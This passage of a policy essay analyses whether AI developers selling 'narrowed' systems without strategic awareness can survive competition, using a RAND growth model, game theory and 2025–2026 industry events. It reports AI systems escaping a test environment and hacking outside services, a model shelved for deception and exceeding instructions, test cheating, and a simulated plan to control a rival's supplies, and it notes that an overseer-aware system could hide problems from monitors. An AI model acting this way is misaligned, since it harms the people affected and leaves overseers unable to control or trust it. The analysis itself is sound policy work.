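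Meta could build such a narrow strategist because Diplomacy has fixed rules and many recorded games. Cicero learned from about 40,000 games that included players' messages, and it could also practise against copies of itself. A defence ministry has no comparable record of wars between modern powers. It can train a planner on simulated wars instead, but the simulation has to include anything that might decide the outcome, such as whether a neutral country will close its ports, and each addition makes it less like a board game.

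### The price of going without agents

Governments also want economic growth, and a government that kept AI in an advisory role might give up a lot of it. In a RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate how much by comparing two extreme futures for an advanced economy. In Tool World, AI remains a collection of specialised systems that help people work. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, work without supervision and copy themselves.

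The model starts with a standard equation for a country's output:

Y = K^0.35 × [T × (W + ωN)]^0.65

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, T is the level of technology, W is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people. In Tool World, N is zero. Suppose an economy has 100 human workers and adds 50 agents, each worth four people. Its effective workforce rises from 100 to 300. With the same capital and technology, its output roughly doubles, because 3^0.65 is about 2.04.

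Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and their number depends on how much computing power the country has bought. Higher output pays for more computing power to run more agents, which in turn produce more output and ideas. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling computing costs can also make the number of agents grow faster than the hardware.

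Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing values at random from wide ranges. For instance, an agent could be worth between 1 and 10 ordinary workers, and a country could spend between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on computing hardware. Growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points, while the median gap was 2.6 points.

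Tool World came out ahead in about 2 per cent of the runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs, agents were inefficient and the country had little computing power for them. Human researchers have AI assistants only in Tool World's research equations, which may also help explain why it sometimes came out ahead.

The report is inconsistent about how much larger Agent World's economy would be by 2045. It gives the ratio as "nearly four times" in one place, three times in others, about 3.6 times in its key findings and 3.55 in its detailed results. These figures are a poor guide to a typical run, because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. Compounding the median growth rates, 4.6 and 2.0 per cent, over 20 years gives a ratio of about 1.65. If nine runs ended with that ratio and a tenth with a ratio of 21, the average would be about 3.6.

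Sytsma then estimates that Tool World would have to provide safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the country's 2025 output to make up for producing less. This is a total for the whole period, with future output discounted at 8 per cent a year, and it amounts to between 10 and 23 per cent of everything Tool World would produce. The lowest figure is for the most cautious planner, who gives little weight to the rare runs with very high growth.

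Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, and a rough calculation supports that. The least cautious planner in the report values output by its square root. Tool World would need 23 per cent more output to match Agent World, so this planner values Agent World about 1.11 times as much (√1.23). A 10 per cent chance that AI agents would destroy all output from the start would cancel that advantage, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. More cautious planners would accept only a smaller chance.

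The model contains no such disaster because it assumes that developers know how to keep agents safe and aligned with human interests. It also leaves out the harms of moving to an economy run by agents, such as unemployment and political unrest. By design, human population growth limits Tool World's growth, so Sytsma finds it unsurprising that Agent World usually wins. The model also assumes that agents can replace people completely. If agents needed people to work alongside them, Agent World would grow significantly more slowly.

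No quantity in the model represents strategic awareness, so an agent that designs better batteries counts the same whether or not it knows how a coup works. The largest gains come in runs where agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers, and much research has no human opponent. The model compares autonomy with assistance, but it also mixes in general ability, because Agent World's systems can do every job while Tool World's are specialised. A country could in principle fill its laboratories with independent agents that understand chemistry well but know little about politics. But if the cheapest capable agent is an adapted general model, a government that only wants growth will get strategic awareness as well.

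Sytsma's model also has no rival countries, although rivalry could matter more to a government than the lost income. If two equal economies grew at the median rates for Agent World and Tool World, the Agent World economy would be about 65 per cent larger after 20 years. A finance ministry might accept that gap for the sake of safety, but a defence ministry would see an opponent that could afford a much larger army. In the median run, enabling agents to copy themselves a year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of a year's output.

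### What governments mean by control

Governments that want powerful AI also want to stay in charge of it, but their rules for weapons mostly concern who makes the decisions, rather than how much the AI understands. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and a strategically aware weapon could meet the standard.

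Procurement has produced a much sharper conflict. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks and supplied Maven's language model, but Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions. In March the Pentagon formally declared the company's products a supply-chain risk and ordered their removal within 180 days.

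The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Vincent (October 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, but an appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon by two votes to one in September. As of 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote about the dispute in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

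The Pentagon chose to remove a model that its main targeting system depended on, and that it could not easily replace, rather than accept two limits on how it could use the model. This is strong evidence that a military customer may reject a supplier's restrictions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). But the dispute was about the government's control over its supplier. Anthropic's prohibitions did not remove any of Claude's knowledge, and the companies that have since agreed to supply classified networks (OpenAI, Google and SpaceX) also sell general-purpose models.

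Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has raised the question of people's control over AI itself. On 30 November 2026 he called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four conditions for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will propose when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

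- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A strategically aware system could satisfy all of these conditions. Disclosure and outside checks apply to the developer, whatever its model understands. The condition that people can tell when an AI is going wrong might affect the model more, because a system that understands its overseers is better placed to hide a problem from them. If tests showed that overseers could reliably detect problems only in models that knew little about them, the compact could become a reason to limit what models understand.

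A defence ministry could then ask for a campaign planner that models the enemy's commanders but not its own supervisors. Such a system would be difficult to build because a campaign plan assigns tasks to a chain of command. The planner therefore needs information about who gives orders to whom, and some of the people in that chain can also switch the planner off.

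## Can a developer that sells narrowed systems survive competition?

Whether narrowed AI survives depends on how much its sellers can earn once a rival offers something stronger. Some buyers will pay more for a strategic system, but it doesn't follow that narrowed systems will disappear, as arguments that the market favours strategic AI often conclude. Manufacturers still sell vans even though lorries carry more.

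### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to sell a narrowed system or a strategic one. The table gives their yearly profits in invented units, with the first developer's profit first.

| | Second sells narrowed | Second sells strategic |
|---|---|---|
| **First sells narrowed** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **First sells strategic** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the second developer sells a narrowed system, the first earns 6 by doing the same and 9 by selling a strategic one. If the second sells a strategic system, the first earns 2 with a narrowed system and 4 with a strategic one. The first therefore earns more with a strategic system either way, and the second faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sell strategic systems and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had sold narrowed ones.

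The narrowed seller in this game still makes a profit of 2 against a strategic rival. It disappears only because its owners could make 4 by switching to a strategic system. Owners who cared enough about safety to give up the extra profit could keep selling narrowed systems, at least for a while. But a rival that earns 9 has four and a half times as much to spend on its next model, so the narrowed system may fall further behind each year.

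### When some customers stay

Now suppose that hospitals, banks and other cautious or regulated customers keep buying the narrowed system, so that its seller earns 5 against a strategic rival instead of 2. A developer facing a narrowed rival still does better by selling a strategic system, which earns 9 rather than 6. But if the rival is strategic, the developer now does better by staying narrowed, since switching would reduce its earnings from 5 to 4. The market therefore splits, with one developer selling each kind. Both would prefer to be the one earning 9, so each has a reason to try to sell a strategic system first.

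The same numbers can describe a market with many developers that meet one another at random. Let x be the share that sell strategic systems, and b the profit of a narrowed seller that meets a strategic one. The two kinds earn the same on average when

6(1 − x) + bx = 9(1 − x) + 4x, or x = 3/(b − 1)

All developers sell strategic systems when b is 4 or less, but only three-quarters do at b = 5. Narrowed systems can therefore survive in a market where most developers sell strategic ones, and the incentives premise would still be true of that market.

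The outcome also depends on where the narrowed seller's extra 3 comes from. If the cautious customers would otherwise have bought nothing, the strategic seller still earns 9. If they would otherwise have bought the strategic system, the strategic seller's profit falls from 9 to 6, which is no more than it would earn by staying narrowed, so neither developer would gain by being the first to sell a strategic system.

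Anything that makes strategic systems more expensive to sell has a similar effect. In the original game, both developers still sell strategic systems if the extra cost to each strategic seller is less than 2. If the cost is between 2 and 3, one developer sells strategic systems and the other sells narrowed ones. Above 3, both sell narrowed systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If a strategic seller spent 5 units on computing, such monitoring would cost it 1, and both developers would still sell strategic systems.

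### What keeps cautious customers loyal

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They ask why a company would develop AI responsibly, by which they mean testing a system thoroughly and being willing to delay or abandon it. They find that the incentives come from the same three sources as in other industries: customers, liability law and regulation. Customers who know how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it, and a company that sells one will lose its good reputation.

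Customers can choose the safer product only if they can tell which one it is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate. The problem is worse for a developer that sells narrowed systems, because hospitals and insurers can't easily check how much an agent understands. A rival could describe a strategic system as narrowed, charge less, and win the hospital's business, which would push b back towards 2.

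Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. A regulator that tested what AI models understand could likewise help narrowed systems compete, because hospitals would then have to buy a model that passed. Existing liability law, by contrast, mostly rewards better supervision.

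A narrowed seller's survival also depends on how much being first is worth. The first company to sell a product can secure scarce data and staff, and win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch. But a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that the later entrant's advantage is often larger. Their own analysis assumes, as a pessimistic case, that being first is at least moderately valuable. If it is worth little, a narrowed seller could follow a year behind at lower cost and serve customers who are in no hurry.

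The most serious threat to a developer of narrowed systems may be a competitor that sells strategically aware AI to cautious customers too. The competitor could sell a bank the same model it sells everyone else, but with a spending limit, fewer tools and a person to approve each payment. The bank would get the predictability it wanted, and the competitor would spread its training costs over both kinds of customer. The developer of narrowed systems would keep only customers who need more than these limits, such as those who need a very cheap specialist or whose regulator restricts the knowledge built into a model.

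Responsible development is also different from narrowing. A company could do everything Askell and colleagues ask and still sell a strategically aware system, if it had good evidence that the system was safe.

### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that competition acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals. Selection requires that systems differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. Commercial AI seems to meet all three requirements, since developers release many versions, build new models with the methods that worked for old ones, and withdraw models that don't sell. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that hold back will lose. He also expects the AI systems that spread most to be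 those good at gaining influence.

Bengio and colleagues observe that leading AI companies now concentrate on general-purpose agents that can plan and act across almost every human task. They also warn that competitive pressure may make developers less careful. The companies' shared direction could be a result of competition driving out developers that sell narrowed systems, but the companies may also just have the same ambitions, or the same untested belief about what customers want.

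Selection can leave more than one type of developer in the market. Biologists use calculations like the one above to explain why aggressive and peaceful animals can coexist in one species. With b = 5, if 95 per cent of developers sell strategic systems, they average 4.25 and the narrowed sellers average 5.05, so the narrowed share grows. If only 25 per cent sell strategic systems, they average 7.75 and the narrowed sellers average 5.75, so the strategic share grows.

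Selection also acts only on differences that affect sales. Suppose two purchasing agents negotiate equally well, but one also understands its own off switch. Customers who see the same savings from both will not favour either, so competition does not directly encourage or discourage that kind of awareness. Whichever agent is cheaper to build will spread. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more convincing for independence, which customers notice every day, than for an understanding of overseers.

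### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers can see where competition is taking them, which animals cannot, and they can try to agree on something better. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this easier:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating on the others.
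- They all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Raising the narrowed seller's profit from 2 to 5 meets the third condition, but it doesn't lead both developers to narrow, because a lone strategic seller can still earn 9. Trust doesn't solve this either, because a developer certain that its rival would stay narrowed would earn more by going strategic. Trust becomes useful once going strategic alone is less profitable. If fines cut the lone strategic seller's profit from 9 to 5 and the other profits are as in the original game, a developer does better by narrowing if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to narrow.

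Developers also meet in the same market year after year, so each can narrow for as long as the other does. Let d be the chance that the market continues on the same terms for another year. A developer that keeps to the arrangement earns 6 a year, while one that breaks it earns 9 once and 4 a year after that. Keeping to it pays more if

6/(1 − d) > 9 + 4d/(1 − d), or d > 0.6

If the rival takes two years to notice and respond, d has to be above about 0.77. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, which is when they gain most from cheating.

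Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause does give OpenAI a way to lower its standards, but it might also discourage rivals from lowering theirs, since they have less to gain if they expect OpenAI to match them. This only works on a rival with something to lose, so a small developer far behind the leaders might release a dangerous system anyway.

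Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023 it had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His explanation is close to the reasoning of a developer in the original game, which earns 2 if it holds back alone. It is also good evidence that a company founded on concern about safety felt competitive pressure, though no published figure shows what a pause would have cost.

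By September OpenAI was looking for an agreement with rival developers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with them, according to Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Altman then told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). OpenAI supports voluntary standards among the leading developers now, and mandatory national rules for the few that build the most capable systems (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

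Agreement has been harder to reach. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described three proposals discussed in the industry and the difficulty of getting every leading developer to accept the same one. The number of developers alone makes this hard. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two developers but only 53 per cent with six.

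On 30 November OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at a series of thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing. It would limit capability in general, so it wouldn't by itself lead anyone to sell a model whose understanding of power lagged behind its other skills.

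An agreement to sell weaker products would also resemble a cartel. In the original game, it raises the developers' combined profit from 8 to 12, while their customers lose the value the stronger systems would have given them. Askell and colleagues contrast a price war, which hurts companies but helps the public, with a race to cut safety, which can hurt both. The public gains from an agreement to narrow only if the harm it prevents exceeds the value customers lose.

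### What developers have held back

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a leading developer can delay some of its work and stay in the market. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. As of 18 August, its largest planned trial-and-error training runs were still on hold, although smaller runs and work on customer products continued (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

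OpenAI had also slowed work on an upcoming model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September it had concluded that Astra did have them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and had launched the model by 11 September, about five weeks after announcing the slowdown.

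On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model was too deceptive, and it went beyond its instructions without checking back. Both faults would also have annoyed paying customers, so the decision may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. In November OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. By early December, however, it was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

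Anthropic has limited who can use its strongest models. It offers Claude Fable to customers in general and restricts Claude Mythos, from the same family, to a smaller group. This arrangement threatens a seller of narrowed systems most, because one developer serves both the wide market and the customers it trusts with more. The general version hasn't been narrowed to remove strategic awareness, since Claude Fable 5 planned to control a competitor's supplies in the vending-machine simulation.

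Microsoft has come closest to announcing narrowed systems as a strategy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who then led its AI division, set out a plan for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that would mostly work on particular problems and have limited independence. His examples included medical diagnosis and clean energy, which can require great skill but little understanding of power. He also wanted an AI companion for everyone, which would need a much broader understanding of people. Microsoft could afford this plan because it also sold OpenAI's general models through its cloud service, so the plan is little evidence of whether a company could survive by selling only narrowed systems.

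| Decision | What the developer limited |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Development schedule |
| OpenAI's delay of Astra | Release date |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one model |
| Anthropic's former promise to pause | Training and release dates |
| Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos | Access |
| Anthropic's weakening of Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skills | Knowledge |
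| Microsoft's plan for humanist superintelligence | Subject matter and freedom to act |

Opus 4.7 is the only product in the table whose developer tried to remove knowledge, and that knowledge was about hacking. None of these companies has tried to sell a model with less knowledge of rivals, institutions or its own overseers.

### Do customers pay for restraint?

Demand for Astra was strong even though OpenAI described it as dangerous. Within days of the launch, people were using the model so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones, as Siddiqui reports. The warning may not have worried customers because the danger was mainly to other people, whose computers an attacker might break into. Astra also came with stronger safeguards than earlier models, which suggests that safeguards needn't drive customers away.

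The clearest case of a customer leaving over restrictions is the Pentagon, which ordered the removal of Claude when Anthropic would not drop two limits on its use. Some consumers instead downloaded Claude during the dispute, sending it to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. But they paid nothing to download it, and they were supporting a company's stand on surveillance and weapons rather than choosing a model with less knowledge.

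Lehane argues that strong safeguards help sales, because people and governments won't adopt technology they don't trust. That is plausible, but Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and gives no sales figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the Future of Life Institute's 2025 grades for how well seven developers had prepared for extreme risks from future AI. None scored above a D, and the seven included several of the industry's largest companies, which suggests that this kind of trust had little effect on sales at the time. Most customers had probably never seen the grades, so the grades don't show what buyers would do with better information.

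OpenAI's full order book may also make caution look cheaper than it usually is. A developer that can't serve all its existing customers loses few sales by delaying its next model for a month. Once it has spare computing power, each month of delay leaves machines idle and gives rivals time to win the customers who are waiting.
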